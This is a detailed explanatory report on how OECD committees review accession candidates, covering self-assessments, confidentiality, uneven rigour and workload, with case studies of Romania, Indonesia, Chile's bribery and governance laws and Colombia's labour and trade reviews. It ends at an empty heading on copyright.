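Thailand has reported the most recent progress. On 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul said the Regulatory Policy Committee had found Thailand's legal framework consistent with OECD recommendations. Xinhua's *Thailand passes 1st regulatory review for OECD membership* (2026) presents this as a pass, but Anutin also expected a letter with further recommendations by the end of the year. In Indonesia's procedure, a committee chair may send such a letter during a review, before the committee adopts its formal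 opinion. If Thailand's procedure works the same way, the committee may not have finished its review.

In October 2026 the Thai news site Bangkokbiznews reported that Thailand's government aimed to join the OECD within two years. Joining in late 2028 would be a little over four years after the OECD Council opened discussions. Latvia and Lithuania took less time than that, but Colombia and Costa Rica took longer.

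### What a self-assessment can get wrong

A government can describe its laws accurately and still give a false picture of the country. The Brazilian news site UOL obtained Brazil's memorandum while it was still confidential, and Curto News' *Report reveals that, to win a place in the OECD* summarises UOL's findings on the environmental chapter. The government claimed complete alignment and listed laws and programmes as support. It cited the 2009 climate law without mentioning that Brazil had missed the law's 2020 targets, and the national climate fund without mentioning that the government had stopped paying into it in 2019. It also listed the Amazon Fund, which President Bolsonaro had shelved in his first year in office.

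A committee does not have to rely on the candidate's account. According to the Brazilian government's guide to the process, missions, questionnaires, interviews and technical visits follow the memorandum. The committee also has the Secretariat's background report. Reviewers can easily check claims about deforestation because satellites measure it. It is much harder to see from Paris whether labour inspectors visit factories or whether a regulator gives in to ministers.

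Scores can also be too generous, because a ministry that reports a gap has to write an action plan and perhaps fight for a new law, while one that reports full compliance has nothing more to do for the moment. The candidate as a whole gains little from inflated scores, since a committee can withhold its opinion until the country has adopted the reforms, and the candidate pays for the extra time. But the government that writes the memorandum may not be the one that has to answer for it. Bolsonaro's government dated its letter two days before the first round of an election he went on to lose.

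Some ministries also lack the staff or expertise to do the job well. Indonesia has received technical and financial support from seven countries, including Japan and Australia, and has sent officials to the Secretariat as interns. The Inter-American Development Bank has a $0.5 million project to help Argentina with its memorandum and the first stages of accession, according to the Early Warning System's *Support for Argentina's Accession Process to the OECD*. In a federal country, the gap may be outside the ministries. All 972 officials Brazil counted were federal, although states and municipalities run most of its public schools.

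The questionnaires and committee discussions will eventually expose a weak ministry, and the Secretariat can offer it technical help. The other ministries cannot go ahead without it, because the country's accession moves only as fast as its slowest review.

Unions, companies and campaign groups often know where practice departs from the law, but they can correct a memorandum only if they can read it. FIDH's *CSO guide to OECD accession* tells civil society groups that the candidate publishes the document. But Indonesia's roadmap does not require publication, and Brazil kept its memorandum secret for more than two years. The Washington Brazil Office's *OECD Convention* objected that Brazilians could not check how their government was describing the country.

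A citizen's request for information finally forced a decision on whether to publish the memorandum. The foreign ministry refused the request, citing Brazilian rules on preparatory documents and the confidentiality clause in the roadmap. The Comissão Mista de Reavaliação de Informações' *Decisão CMRI nº 125/2025/CMRI/CC/PR* (2025) recounts the several appeals that followed. On 10 February 2025 the ministry told the Secretariat that it intended to publish, and by the end of the month the memorandum was on its website. The OECD's confidentiality clause was evidently not much of an obstacle once Brazil wanted to publish.

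## How one committee conducts its review

A committee has to check whether its part of the Initial Memorandum is accurate. Committees typically meet only two or three times a year, according to FIDH's *Civil society guide to influencing the OECD accession process*, so the Secretariat does most of the investigating. Delegates from member governments use the meetings to question the candidate and decide what it has to change.

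### From questionnaire to formal opinion

The OECD's roadmap for Indonesia sets the order of the main steps but lets each committee organise its own review. The Secretariat first gathers information, partly through questionnaires that the candidate's ministries and agencies answer. These can fill in what the memorandum left out. If a memorandum cites a law on environmental permits, for example, the Secretariat can ask how many permits the agency refused last year and how many inspectors it employs.

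Secretariat staff often also visit the country on a fact-finding mission. They meet officials, journalists and civil society groups, so they hear from people who had no hand in the memorandum. Business at OECD, which represents business in the organisation's work, collects problems that companies meet in candidate countries and raises them during the process, according to its *OECD Enlargement*.

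The Secretariat then writes a background report, and the committee bases its discussion with the candidate on it. Governments send delegations to Paris for these discussions. In January 2026, Romania's finance minister led one that included experts from several ministries and the central bank, according to Năstase's *FinMin Nazare leads Romania's delegation to Paris for EDRC assessment* (2026).

The delegates also meet without the candidate, so they can discuss its answers among themselves and argue about which reforms to require. FIDH says that committees spend their first meetings on the country's situation and start discussing specific requirements by the second or third.

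The committee's chair may then write to the government, setting out the problems the committee found, its recommendations and the next steps. This letter is probably the most useful document a candidate receives during a review because, unlike the general Core Principles, it can specify which law has to change.

Further rounds follow as the government passes laws and sends in evidence. Members can lend experts to help. In Romania's tax review, ten subsidiary groups of the Committee on Fiscal Affairs each made their own assessment. *Finance Ministry announces Romania's successful completion of OECD Committee on Fiscal Affairs* (Lupășteanu, 2026) describes successive rounds of clarifications, extra documents and adjustments. Romania also amended its tax procedure code, changing its rules on transfer pricing and on settling disputes with other countries' tax authorities.

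When the committee is satisfied, it adopts its formal opinion, which may also recommend further steps.

| Step | Who does the work | Who decides | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Secretariat asks; ministries answer | Secretariat | Usually nothing |
| Fact-finding mission | Secretariat staff | Secretariat | Whatever the people they meet choose to report |
| Background report | Secretariat | Secretary-General decides on publication | Sometimes the report, without the final evaluation |
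| Discussion with the candidate | Delegates and the candidate's officials | Committee | Usually only that it took place |
| Closed session | Delegates of member governments | Committee | Nothing |
| Chair's letter | Committee chair | Committee | Nothing, unless the OECD and the candidate agree to disclose it |
| Formal opinion | Committee, with the Secretariat's support | Committee | The candidate's announcement that it has passed |

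### What "aligned" means in different committees

Most of the legal instruments in Croatia's review are not binding, as in Brazil's case. The Croatian Foreign Ministry's *State Secretary Lucić* counts 263 instruments, of which only 34 are Decisions or international agreements. Committees with binding texts can ask more exact questions.

The Working Group on Bribery examines each country in phases, and in the first it compares the country's law with its convention. For its report on Romania, the OECD (2023) went through the convention article by article, including those on the bribery offence, companies' liability, penalties, jurisdiction and enforcement. A lawyer could repeat most of this comparison and get the same answers.

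The second phase covers practice as well as law. The OECD (2024) recommended that Romania widen its offence of foreign bribery, raise the penalties and make sure cases reach law enforcement promptly. Croatia's second-phase review, which the group adopted in December 2024, also covered how the country applies its rules. Croatia had been a party to the convention for less than a year, so it had little enforcement to show. A lack of prosecutions may mean that a country's exporters are honest or that nobody is looking for bribes. The group therefore has to judge whether investigators have the staff, powers and independence to bring a case if one arises.

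According to the Croatian Ministry of Justice's *Croatia successfully concludes discussion in OECD Working Party on Bribery*, the Working Party gives its accession opinion once the candidate has met the key legislative, organisational and institutional recommendations. "Aligned" here means that the candidate's law matches the convention and that someone can enforce that law.

The Investment Committee's main texts are the two codes on capital movements and cross-border services. They are binding too, but a country can comply and still keep restrictions if it lists them as reservations. For example, if two countries bar foreigners from buying farmland and only one has listed the ban as an agreed reservation, only that country complies, even though both bans affect foreign buyers in the same way. The codes also have a "standstill" principle, which is meant to stop countries from adding new restrictions.

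The committee's requirements also depend on the type of transaction. Indonesia has to free long-term capital movements, such as equity investment, but for short-term ones it needs only a timetable for abolishing the remaining controls. So the committee can find a candidate aligned based partly on reforms it has promised but not yet made.

The demands can be specific. In May 2026, Bulgaria still had to amend its foreign investment screening system so that investors from OECD countries outside the EU received equal treatment, according to Economic.bg's *Bulgaria is nearing the end of the technical phase of its accession* (2026). A reviewer can check whether this has been done by reading the amended law.

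The Health Committee works mainly from broad principles. The OECD asks it to consider whether Indonesia's health system can deliver safe and appropriate care to all social groups, whether the country can afford the system, and whether it is ready for emergencies. The principles set no maximum waiting time or minimum level of spending. The education principles include providing quality education for all, which no member has fully achieved. The delegates have to compare the candidate with the range of existing members, some of which have serious problems. The easiest item to verify is whether the country can supply internationally comparable health data.

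Broad principles allow a committee to be either lenient or demanding, because a candidate can't prove that it has met them or that a further request falls outside them. The Economic and Development Review Committee, which also uses broad principles, gave Romania a favourable opinion in March 2026. One of its principles was a sound framework for macroeconomic policy, according to Romania Insider's *Romania announces “decisive step” towards joining the OECD* (2026). At the time, Romania was aiming for a budget deficit of 6.2%, and the OECD warned in its economic survey that the country's public finances had deteriorated significantly. The committee was presumably judging Romania's policies and institutions, and where they were heading, more than the state of the budget.

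### Indonesia's 60 percent

Indonesia presented its environmental policies to the Environment Policy Committee in April 2026. Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, later said the assessment had found that about 60 percent of these policies aligned with OECD legal instruments. ANTARA, which reported the figure, does not explain how it was calculated.

The number could mean several things. If the committee were responsible for ten instruments, Indonesia could score 60 percent by fully complying with six and ignoring four. It could also average 60 percent by doing 60 percent of what each instrument requires, but then it would have ten sets of rules to fix. Taken literally, the minister's words describe a third measure, the share of Indonesian policies that match OECD texts. That share would depend on whether officials counted a forestry programme as one policy or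 five.

It is also unclear who made this assessment. The committee was hearing from Indonesia for the first time, and committees usually establish the facts before drawing conclusions. The figure may therefore come from the government's own memorandum, perhaps with corrections by the Secretariat.

On any of these readings, the figure covers only the test on legal instruments, not the comparison with best practice. The Core Principles for that comparison include rigorously investigating violence against environmental defenders and working towards an end to environmentally harmful subsidies. A simple percentage also gives every item the same weight, so a rule about publishing pollution data could count as much as one about protecting forests.

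The minister also said Indonesia was prepared to expand its action plans on energy, climate change, environmental information and cross-border pollution, which suggests that the reviewers wanted more in those areas. ANTARA does not list deforestation among these subjects, although the roadmap sets a 2030 deadline for stopping it. The omission does not show that the committee was satisfied on deforestation, because the committee may not have reached its detailed demands yet.

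The committee has no passing score for Indonesia. It could adopt its opinion while small gaps remain, or withhold it at 95 percent if the missing part is a reform it considers essential.

### A published assessment of Romania's aid policy

The final evaluations in accession reviews are confidential, but the OECD has published a similar assessment from another procedure. In July 2024, Romania asked to join the Development Assistance Committee, a group of aid donors, as an Associate, a status that doesn't require OECD membership. The committee's decision about Romania was not one of the 25 opinions Romania needs for OECD membership, and the committee is not on Indonesia's list of reviewing committees.

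The steps were still much the same. Romania submitted a self-assessment, and in January 2025 the committee agreed to a review. Secretariat staff visited Bucharest from 7 to 10 July. The committee discussed the request in November, and the Council approved it in December. The OECD's *Romania’s readiness for accession to the DAC* (2026) contains the Secretariat's findings on five conditions.

| Condition | Main evidence | Assessment |
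|---|---|---|
| Policies, institutions and accountability for aid | An aid law, a strategy and an agency, but only a "nascent" system for monitoring and evaluation | Relatively favourable |
| Aid above 0.20% of national income or $100 million a year, or a dated commitment to get there | $587.2 million in 2024, equal to 0.16% | Favourable |
| Information on alignment with the committee's 14 legal instruments | Self-assessment supplied; Romania adhered to four | Favourable |
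| Detailed aid statistics for at least two years | Detailed reporting since 2015 | Favourable |
| Regular attendance for at least two years | Took part from 2018 | Favourable |

Romania met the second condition because it had to pass only one of the alternatives. It had also promised to give 0.33% of national income by 2030, but the Secretariat thought it was unlikely to reach that target. The condition on legal instruments was to provide information, so Romania could do well on it while adhering to fewer than a third of the instruments. It promised to adhere to the rest on joining.

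The Secretariat listed six areas for improvement, including steadier aid budgets, better accountability and enough staff, but its overall conclusion was positive. A footnote describes the conditions as "by nature, somewhat flexible and subjective". Readers can see how the Secretariat reached its conclusion, even if they disagree with it, whereas with a formal opinion on membership, outsiders normally learn only that the candidate has passed.

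### Romania's opinions from January to April 2026

Romania had 13 of its 25 opinions by 9 April 2025, according to AGERPRES's *PM Ciolacu* (2025), and 17 by the end of that year. It then received seven more in about three months.

| Opinion | Committee | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18th | Chemicals and Biotechnology | Early January |
| 19th | Environment Policy | Announced 13 January |
| 20th | Fiscal Affairs | Announced 9 February |
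| 21st | Financial Markets | 26 February |
| 22nd | Public Governance | 27 February |
| 23rd | Economic and Development Review | Announced 17 March |
| 24th | Investment | 2 April |

The finance ministry announced the tax opinion without giving its number, but it must be the 20th, because it came between the 19th and the 21st.

Dumitrescu reports in *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval* that the chemicals opinion followed work on pollution controls and the illegal pesticide trade. Romania Insider's *Romania talks OECD membership in Paris after 19 of 25 dossiers* (2026) reports that the environment ministry announced the next opinion while the finance minister's delegation was in Paris. The foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, called the financial markets opinion one of the most difficult, according to Dumitrescu in *Romania obtains 21st approval for OECD accession out of 25 necessary*.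 Other officials said much the same about tax, public governance and the economic review, so these descriptions do little to help rank the committees by difficulty.

The seven opinions came within three months, but their dates show only when the reviews ended, not how long they took. Romania received its roadmap in June 2022, and the committees worked in parallel, so several reviews could easily finish together once parliament had passed the necessary laws.

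The economic review shows the final stage in more detail. The committee discussed the draft survey of Romania's economy on 13 January (Schmidt and Thirion, 2026, *OECD Economic Surveys*). The Secretariat staff who wrote it used data up to 6 March, so they were still working on the text weeks after the meeting. The finance minister, Alexandru Nazare, announced the formal opinion on 17 March. He described the survey's recommendations as options from which Romania was free to choose (Lupășteanu, 2026, *Finance Ministry secures third opinion in OECD accession process, says Minister Nazare*). They were evidently not conditions for the opinion, which he already had.

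Nazare also said that the two opinions still missing did not directly concern Romania. That is hard to accept for the Investment Committee's opinion, which came next, because 11 Romanian bodies took part in that review, from the central bank to the bar association (Năstase, 2026, *OECD accession is not just diplomatic target but also transformative process*). On 1 July Romania still had 24 opinions, according to AGERPRES's *Niculescu* (2026).

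### Which reforms must come before the opinion

Each committee decides which reforms a candidate must adopt before entry and which can wait.

Laws are the easiest thing to require in advance. Before the Public Governance Committee gave its opinion, Romania's parliament created a single transparency register, meant to show more clearly how officials reach public decisions, and passed a law to prevent conflicts of interest when officials leave for private companies (Tanasescu and Klodnischi, 2026, *Romania secures 22nd OECD formal opinion, three more steps to go*). In May 2026 Bulgaria had completed 18 of its 25 reviews but still needed laws on state-owned companies, waste and other subjects. The government wanted parliament to vote on them by the end of July, so that an invitation to join could follow by the end of the year.

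Since the OECD has no procedure for expelling a member, a committee has reason to demand a lot before a candidate joins. But nobody can fully test a law on conflicts of interest until officials start leaving for companies they used to regulate, and a committee that waited for a long record of enforcement in every field would delay candidates for many years. FIDH notes that members do not require full compliance before entry, and that a committee may attach a list of expectations for later. A committee could sensibly require the law, a responsible office and enough staff before it gives its opinion, and leave results that take years to appear for the later reports.

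A candidate can also change its rules after a committee has approved them. Six weeks after Romania announced its tax opinion, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann answered a question from a Romanian member of the European Parliament about limits on tax deductions for payments within multinational groups. He said any such measures should follow OECD standards on transfer pricing and equal treatment, because Romania was a candidate (OECD, 2026). The roadmap for Indonesia has no specific procedure for reopening an opinion after such a change, but the Council could still take the change into account when it decides on membership.

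### Parallel reviews

Under Indonesia's roadmap, all the committees work in parallel, mainly to save time. According to the OECD, 21 committees reviewed Lithuania between February 2016 and April 2018. If they had taken turns, each would have had little more than a month, too little time to ask for a new law and see it passed.

The reviews run in parallel but start and finish at different times, which spreads the work. Indonesia, for example, started early with the environment. If the reviews ran in sequence, a later committee could build on what an earlier one had found, and a small ministry would not have to answer several questionnaires at once. Romania's finance ministry alone was responsible for three opinions.

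### Secrecy and publication

Confidential discussions let a government admit that an agency is failing without the press reporting it the next day. They also let delegates criticise a country that their own governments have to work with. But people who know the country well can't correct a mistake in a document they have never seen. Groups with contacts in Paris can partly get around this, but a local organisation without them may not know when to comment.

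The Working Group on Bribery deliberates in private but publishes its evaluations, including unflattering ones. According to the OECD's *Croatia has made progress in implementing the Anti-Bribery Convention* (2024), Croatia must report in writing on every recommendation by December 2026, and that report will also be public. Candidates have continued to co-operate with the group, so a committee can evidently publish critical findings and still carry out a review. Other committees could publish their evaluations too, though subjects such as state-owned companies may be more sensitive in the candidate country than foreign bribery.

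### Uneven rigour

Bribery reviewers have an agreed text, several review phases and a public record. Health and education reviewers have fewer standards to apply to a candidate, so the result depends more on how hard the delegates press. Officially, though, every formal opinion counts equally, and a country needs all of them.

Candidates can also face stricter treatment than members. The National Law Review's *Italy’s Failure to Uphold Anti-Bribery Convention Exposed by OECD Report* (2025) quotes the working group's finding that Italy had fully implemented 18 recommendations, partially implemented 7 and not implemented 23. Italy remains a member, but the same group can delay a candidate's entry until the candidate has met the key recommendations. A candidate may fairly object to meeting a standard that a founding member has neglected.

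### Too many reviews at once

Eight candidates, each reviewed by about 25 committees, require about 200 formal opinions. By mid-2026, committees had issued more than 40 of these on Romania and Bulgaria combined, while Argentina, Indonesia and Thailand were near the beginning of their reviews.

A committee that meets three times a year and discusses two candidates at each meeting can hold six discussions a year. If eight candidates each needed three discussions, that would make 24 discussions, or about four years of meetings. Some committees have much more to do. If each of the Committee on Fiscal Affairs' ten subsidiary groups assessed all eight candidates, they would have to produce 80 assessments before the committee could finish.

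The OECD suggests several ways to manage the review workload, including extra online meetings, a limit on the number of reviews per meeting, and small groups of delegates or a single lead delegate to do the detailed work. A limit protects the quality of each discussion but makes candidates wait. With a lead delegate, the committee depends on one official having the time and independence to do the job well. Overloaded delegates are also likely to rely more heavily on the Secretariat's report, leaving little peer review.

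### Problems that fall between committees

Some problems belong to several committees. Suppose a local official in Indonesia takes a bribe to approve illegal logging. The Environment Policy Committee looks at deforestation and the enforcement of environmental law, and the Committee for Agriculture looks at whether farm policy encourages forest clearance. The Public Governance Committee reviews the rules on integrity in public office. The Working Group on Bribery mainly deals with bribes to foreign officials, though its principles also mention domestic law. Each could reasonably assume that another was handling the case, or all four could send the government slightly different demands. AI raises the same difficulty, since the Digital Policy Committee is responsible for it but hospitals, banks and public offices all use it.

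The Secretariat is responsible for co-ordinating issues that come before more than one committee. It can compare the draft reports and suggest which committee should take the lead. But each committee adopts its own opinion on its field, and the Council receives the opinions together only at the end, when a gap is hardest to fix.

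## What the reviews required of Chile and Colombia

Chile joined the OECD in May 2010 and Colombia in April 2020. Both passed new laws to satisfy the committees, and enough documents are now public to compare many of those laws with the objections that prompted them. Chile's Congress passed most of the main ones in the few months before the OECD invited Chile to join. Colombia's reviews took more than twice as long. The labour and trade reviews finished last, and in the trade review the United States pressed for changes that American drug and truck manufacturers wanted.

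### Chile's law on bribery by companies

Chile ratified the OECD's convention against bribing foreign officials in 2001, six years before it became a candidate. The convention requires each party to hold companies liable for such bribes, as well as the people who pay them. Chilean law did not allow companies to be held liable, and the Working Group on Bribery recommended a change after its first review in 2004. By 2007 Chile had not acted on this recommendation or on those about penalties, jurisdiction and bank secrecy, according to the OECD's *Review of Implementation of the Convention and 1997 Recommendation*.

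The group made its concerns public that October. The OECD (2007) called on Chile to make companies liable for bribery, raise the penalties for individuals significantly, and let its courts try cases of bribes that Chileans paid abroad or that anyone paid partly in Chile. It also wanted investigators to have easier access to bank records. The group took the exceptional step of scheduling another review of Chile's legislation for the following year.

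The Council adopted Chile's roadmap a month later, and three laws followed in 2009. In April, Law 20,341 raised the penalties for bribery. In August, Law 20,371 let Chilean courts try Chileans who had bribed foreign officials abroad. An OECD follow-up report mentions both laws and a "future law" on companies. Chile published that third law, Law 20,393, on 2 December, thirteen days before the Council invited it to join. The law made companies criminally liable for bribing Chilean or foreign officials, laundering money and financing terrorism.

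Under Law 20,393, Chile's corporate liability law, a company could defend itself by showing that it already had a proper system for preventing the offence, and an outside firm could certify that system. A certificate might protect a company that had documented a system but did little to apply it. In the OECD's *Progress made but Chile should better detect and thoroughly investigate foreign bribery* (2014), the working group told Chile to clarify the law and the certification rules. Domestic sources had revealed only one of Chile's foreign bribery cases, and the group was still asking for easier access to bank records.

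The demand for corporate liability clearly came from a binding OECD instrument. Chile had been under the obligation for years, so its candidacy added a reason to act but no new duty. A US diplomatic cable of November 2009, published by Scoop as *U.S. Support for Chile's OECD Accession*, calls the pursuit of membership a "powerful incentive" for the legislation. The dates support this, since Chile passed three laws in two years of candidacy after three years of ordinary peer review had produced no change on these points.

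### Tax inspectors and bank records

The OECD's standard on tax co-operation requires a country to obtain information that a treaty partner requests, even if a bank holds it. Chile's tax authority could see customers' bank records only in limited circumstances. MercoPress (2010) describes this secrecy as a shield for possible tax evasion.

Law 20,406, also of December 2009, gave the tax authority access to the records. If a customer refuses consent, the authority has to apply to a court. The law dealt with tax officials, and access remained a problem for people investigating foreign bribery.

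This reform helped other governments, because Chile could now help them trace their own taxpayers' money. The November cable described the new legislation as a step forward in relations with the United States. But the demand was based on a common standard. Four members, Switzerland, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg, had withdrawn their reservations to it only in March 2009, nine months before Chile changed its law.

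### Company boards and Codelco

The Corporate Governance Committee was mainly worried about the treatment of minority shareholders. According to the OECD's *Corporate Governance in Chile 2010* (2011), about 50 conglomerates controlled more than 70% of Chile's listed non-financial companies in 2002. In its self-assessment, Chile said its central corporate governance problem was the risk that controlling owners would take money from minority shareholders.

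Suppose a family owns 60% of a listed company and all of one of its suppliers. If the company overpays the supplier by 10 million pesos, the family loses 6 million as a shareholder but gains 10 million as the supplier's owner. The other shareholders lose 4 million. Rules on "related party transactions" are meant to stop deals like this, usually by requiring the company to disclose them and directors with no ties to the family to review them.

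The committee discussed drafts of its report with Chilean representatives in November 2008, April 2009 and November 2009. Between the last two meetings, Congress passed Law 20,382, which President Michelle Bachelet signed on 13 October 2009. The law tightened the rules on related party transactions and inside information, and gave independent directors a larger role in reviewing conflicts of interest. The OECD still wanted Chile to better protect its securities regulator from political interference, and to adopt conflict-of-interest rules for mutual funds and insurers like those it already had for pension funds.

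The committee also examined state-owned companies. Government ministers sat on the board of Codelco, the world's largest copper producer, so the state's roles as owner and regulator overlapped. In October 2009 Congress passed Law 20,392, which removed the ministers and increased the number of independent directors, chosen by open competition. The law also gave the board more authority over the chief executive.

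Ministers kept their seats at two other state companies, the oil company ENAP and the minerals processor ENAMI. A 2008 bill would have made the newer rules for state companies law and extended them from 23 to 28 of Chile's 32 state companies. But Congress put the Codelco law first, and the bill stalled. The OECD said dealing with ENAP and ENAMI was especially important, but the committee completed its review anyway. Karen Poniachik, who coordinated Chile's accession, told InvestChile that ENAP's reform came a few years later.

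These demands came from the OECD's principles on corporate governance and its guidelines on state-owned enterprises, neither of which is binding. Better protection for minority shareholders helps foreign investors, but no member had an obvious commercial reason to care who sat on Codelco's board. The committee was satisfied with reform at the most important state company and a good prospect of reform at the others.

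### The last weeks of Chile's review

Chile had set itself a deadline of December 2009. Scoop's *Chile Passes Hurdles to Become OECD Member* (2009), another US cable, explains that the government wanted membership to count among the achievements of Bachelet's administration, which had three months left in office.

The committees made joining easier for Chile by accepting promises of later action. Chile asked for and received one to three years to comply fully with a number of instruments. The cable lists new environmental institutions among the requirements, and Chile created its environment ministry in January 2010, after the OECD had invited it to join. The Trade Committee asked Chile to report after two years on how it had improved intellectual property protection.

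Chile claimed developing-country status at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can bring easier terms. Switzerland thought this was inconsistent with OECD membership. Shortly before the Council considered the final recommendations on 11 December, Swiss officials proposed that Chile promise to act in other organisations consistently with its position as an OECD member. Mexico had made a similar promise when it joined.

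Switzerland eventually dropped the request and gave its view in its own statement to the Council. Four days later the Council invited Chile to join. Switzerland had based the request on like-mindedness rather than on any of the instruments the committees had reviewed, although its reference to competing on "a level playing field" suggests a commercial concern as well.

### Colombia's 23 reviews

The OECD's *Feuille de route pour l'adhésion de la Colombie à la Convention* (2013) listed 23 committees to review Colombia, three more than for Chile. The Council added education, health, regulatory policy and regional development, and left out steel. All 23 committees applied the same two tests as those now reviewing Indonesia. If Colombia wanted time to implement an instrument, it had to supply a detailed action plan and schedule.

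The OECD lists reforms in Colombia's justice system, state-owned companies, anti-bribery rules and trade, as well as a national policy on industrial chemicals and waste. Two of the reforms closely resemble Chile's and addressed the same OECD texts. Colombia took ministers off the boards of state companies, and Law 1778 of February 2016 made companies liable for bribing foreign officials. Colombia's companies regulator imposes the penalties rather than a criminal court, and the anti-bribery convention allows this.

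By late March 2018, Colombia had only the trade review left to complete. The labour committee had approved its opinion on 22 March, according to *Colombian president says country 'already complies' with OECD standards* (Icso, 2018).

### The labour review

The Council sometimes adapts its common template to one country's problems. Colombia had long been one of the most dangerous countries in the world for trade unionists, and the Council took account of this in Colombia's roadmap. The Core Principles for the Employment, Labour and Social Affairs Committee include full respect for workers' rights, especially the rights and safety of union representatives. Two years later, in its roadmap for Costa Rica, the OECD (2015) asked only for "full respect of labour rights".

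Members wanted more reform in four areas: informal work and subcontracting, enforcement of labour law, collective bargaining, and crimes against trade unionists (Miranda, 2026).

The OECD counts workers as informal if they do not belong to the social security system. Between 60.6% and 60.8% of Colombia's workers were informal from 2016 to 2019, according to the OECD (2022), so the share hardly changed during the last years of the review. Colombia made more progress on associated work co-operatives. Their workers are nominally owners, so a company that hires them through the co-operative can avoid an employer's normal duties. The number of these co-operatives fell, which was much easier to achieve than moving millions of people into formal jobs.

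The problem with collective bargaining was partly legal, because Colombian law lets an employer sign a "collective pact" with workers who do not belong to a union. If the pact offers better terms than the union's agreement, workers have a reason to leave the union. Unions have long complained that employers use pacts to draw members away.

The committee's 2018 opinion is unpublished, but the OECD's *Crimes against trade unionists* (2026) reproduces its recommendations on violence. The committee asked Colombia to:

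- adopt a plan aimed at ending violence against trade unionists altogether;
- keep enough money for the National Protection Unit, which provides bodyguards and vehicles for people under threat, and carry out a new scheme to protect whole unions;
- keep the prosecutors' special group on these crimes, add a third labour judge, show progress in solving cases and publish yearly figures;
- evaluate the compulsory conciliation stage in criminal cases about violations of union rights;
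- have the riot police's use of force examined critically and independently.

Several of these are requests to keep or extend what Colombia already had. The committee let Colombia wait until after it joined to demonstrate the hardest result, which was solving the crimes.

Trade unions thought the committee should have waited. The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents unions at the OECD, argued in *Colombia's Accession to the OECD* (2017) that Colombia had made too little progress on the committee's recommendations of April 2015. TUAC wanted the committee to judge what Colombia had done, not what ministers had recently announced. At a briefing attended by people from 18 national delegations, Colombian union leaders went further and called for a halt to the accession (TUAC, *No Progress on Trade Union Rights and Safety in Colombia*).

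The 2018 figures give the unions' case some support. Prosecutors registered 32 killings of trade unionists that year, the most in any year from 2017 to 2025. But armed groups are responsible for much of the violence in rural Colombia, and the labour ministry does not control them. If the committee had waited for the killings to stop, it might have kept Colombia out indefinitely and lost its influence there. It could still have asked for something less, such as a certain number of completed prosecutions, before giving its opinion.

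The labour demands came from the Core Principle in the roadmap and from conventions of the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, rather than from a binding OECD instrument. Some member governments had labour disputes with Colombia under their own trade agreements. For instance, the United States had accepted a complaint in 2016. But spending on bodyguards and prosecutors is hard to explain as a favour to foreign companies.

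### The trade review

The roadmap gave the Trade Committee four short principles: open decision-making on trade policy, market access, protection of intellectual property, and policies on export credits. A complaint about almost any rule that reduces a foreign company's sales could fit under market access or intellectual property.

In *Pre-Accession Recommendations for Colombia* (2018), Business at OECD, which represents companies, listed changes it wanted the OECD to verify before Colombia joined. It also wanted Colombia to promise formally not to reverse them. On 14 February 2018, the US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, sent Colombia's trade minister a letter with his own list, covering market access, copyright and medicines. According to Icso's *Lighthizer outlines list of actions Colombia must take ahead of OECD accession* (2018), he expected Colombia to complete the list before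 the United States would give a positive opinion in the committee that April.

| Subject | Complaint | Closest basis in the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks | Buyers had to scrap an old truck before they could buy a new one | Market access |
| Prices of patented medicines | The health ministry could cut prices outside the normal price controls | Intellectual property |
| Biosimilars (near-copies of biological medicines) | Colombia allowed a shortened route to approval | Market access, in general terms |
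| Copyright | Colombia had not amended its law | Intellectual property |
| Spirits | Regional monopolies treated local producers better than importers | Market access |
| New regulations | The public had two weeks at best to comment on drafts, and sometimes two days | Open decision-making; also the principles on regulatory policy |

The last complaint is the most closely tied to OECD standards, because the OECD asks all its members to consult the public on new regulations. Business at OECD proposed allowing 30 days for comments, which would help Colombian companies and citizens as well as foreign ones. The complaint about spirits also rests on a general principle, non-discrimination. Colombia had already passed a law that removed a discriminatory tax from January 2017, but Business at OECD objected that local distilleries were still exempt from a new 2% levy.

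#### Truck scrapping

Colombia's scrapping rule applied to every new truck, wherever it was made, but in practice it restricted trade because nearly 90% of the affected trucks were imported. The United States exported almost 13,000 trucks to Colombia in 2012, and the market then shrank by more than 70%, partly because of the rule. Business at OECD also described the scheme as a source of corruption.

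The rule limited the competition faced by Colombian hauliers who already owned trucks, and in 2016 they went on strike for more than six weeks, partly over the rule. That September, the government promised to end the one-for-one requirement by January 2019. Business at OECD wanted the date moved to May 2018, so that the requirement would end while President Juan Manuel Santos was still in office.

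A reviewer could reasonably object to the scheme on OECD grounds, because it kept out new competitors and made old trucks valuable as scrap. But the urgency came from truck manufacturers. Colombia had already agreed to end the scheme, and the dispute was over a seven-month difference in timing.

#### Medicines

In 2016 Colombia considered a compulsory licence for imatinib, a leukaemia medicine that Novartis sells as Glivec. Such a licence lets other manufacturers make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent, in return for payment. Colombia eventually cut the price instead. A health ministry circular that year set out how the government could cut the prices of other patented medicines after declaring them to be of public interest.

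Business at OECD argued that a price cut to the level of generic competitors amounted to a compulsory licence without the usual safeguards, such as negotiation with the patent owner and adequate payment. It also objected to the shortened approval route for biosimilars, which it considered unsafe for patients and contrary to World Health Organization guidelines. These arguments are serious but rest mainly on WTO rules and health standards. The paper cites no OECD legal instrument on medicine prices or biosimilars, only the general practice of OECD countries.

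More than 30 organisations, including Oxfam America and the US branch of Doctors Without Borders, answered Lighthizer in Knowledge Ecology International's *U.S. Government Pressure on Colombia in Light of OECD Accession* (2018). They argued that WTO rules allow countries to protect public health in these ways, and that American law also lets the government override patents. They pointed out that Chile, by then an OECD member, was considering a compulsory licence for hepatitis C medicines. This seriously weakens the claim that Colombia was departing from OECD countries' practice.

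Lighthizer had asked Colombia for a "focused and sustained outreach and listening campaign" to address the industry's concerns. Knowledge Ecology International's *Pfizer's efforts to block Colombia's accession to the OECD in 2017-2018* describes emails in which Pfizer gave his office its "red lines" for Colombia's entry. The released emails leave out the detailed demands, so outsiders cannot tell how many the US government adopted. But the demands on medicines look much more like one member's commercial interest than an OECD standard. If the United States believed Colombia was breaking WTO patent rules, it could have brought a case at the WTO, where Colombia could have defended itself before a panel.

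#### Copyright and the outcome

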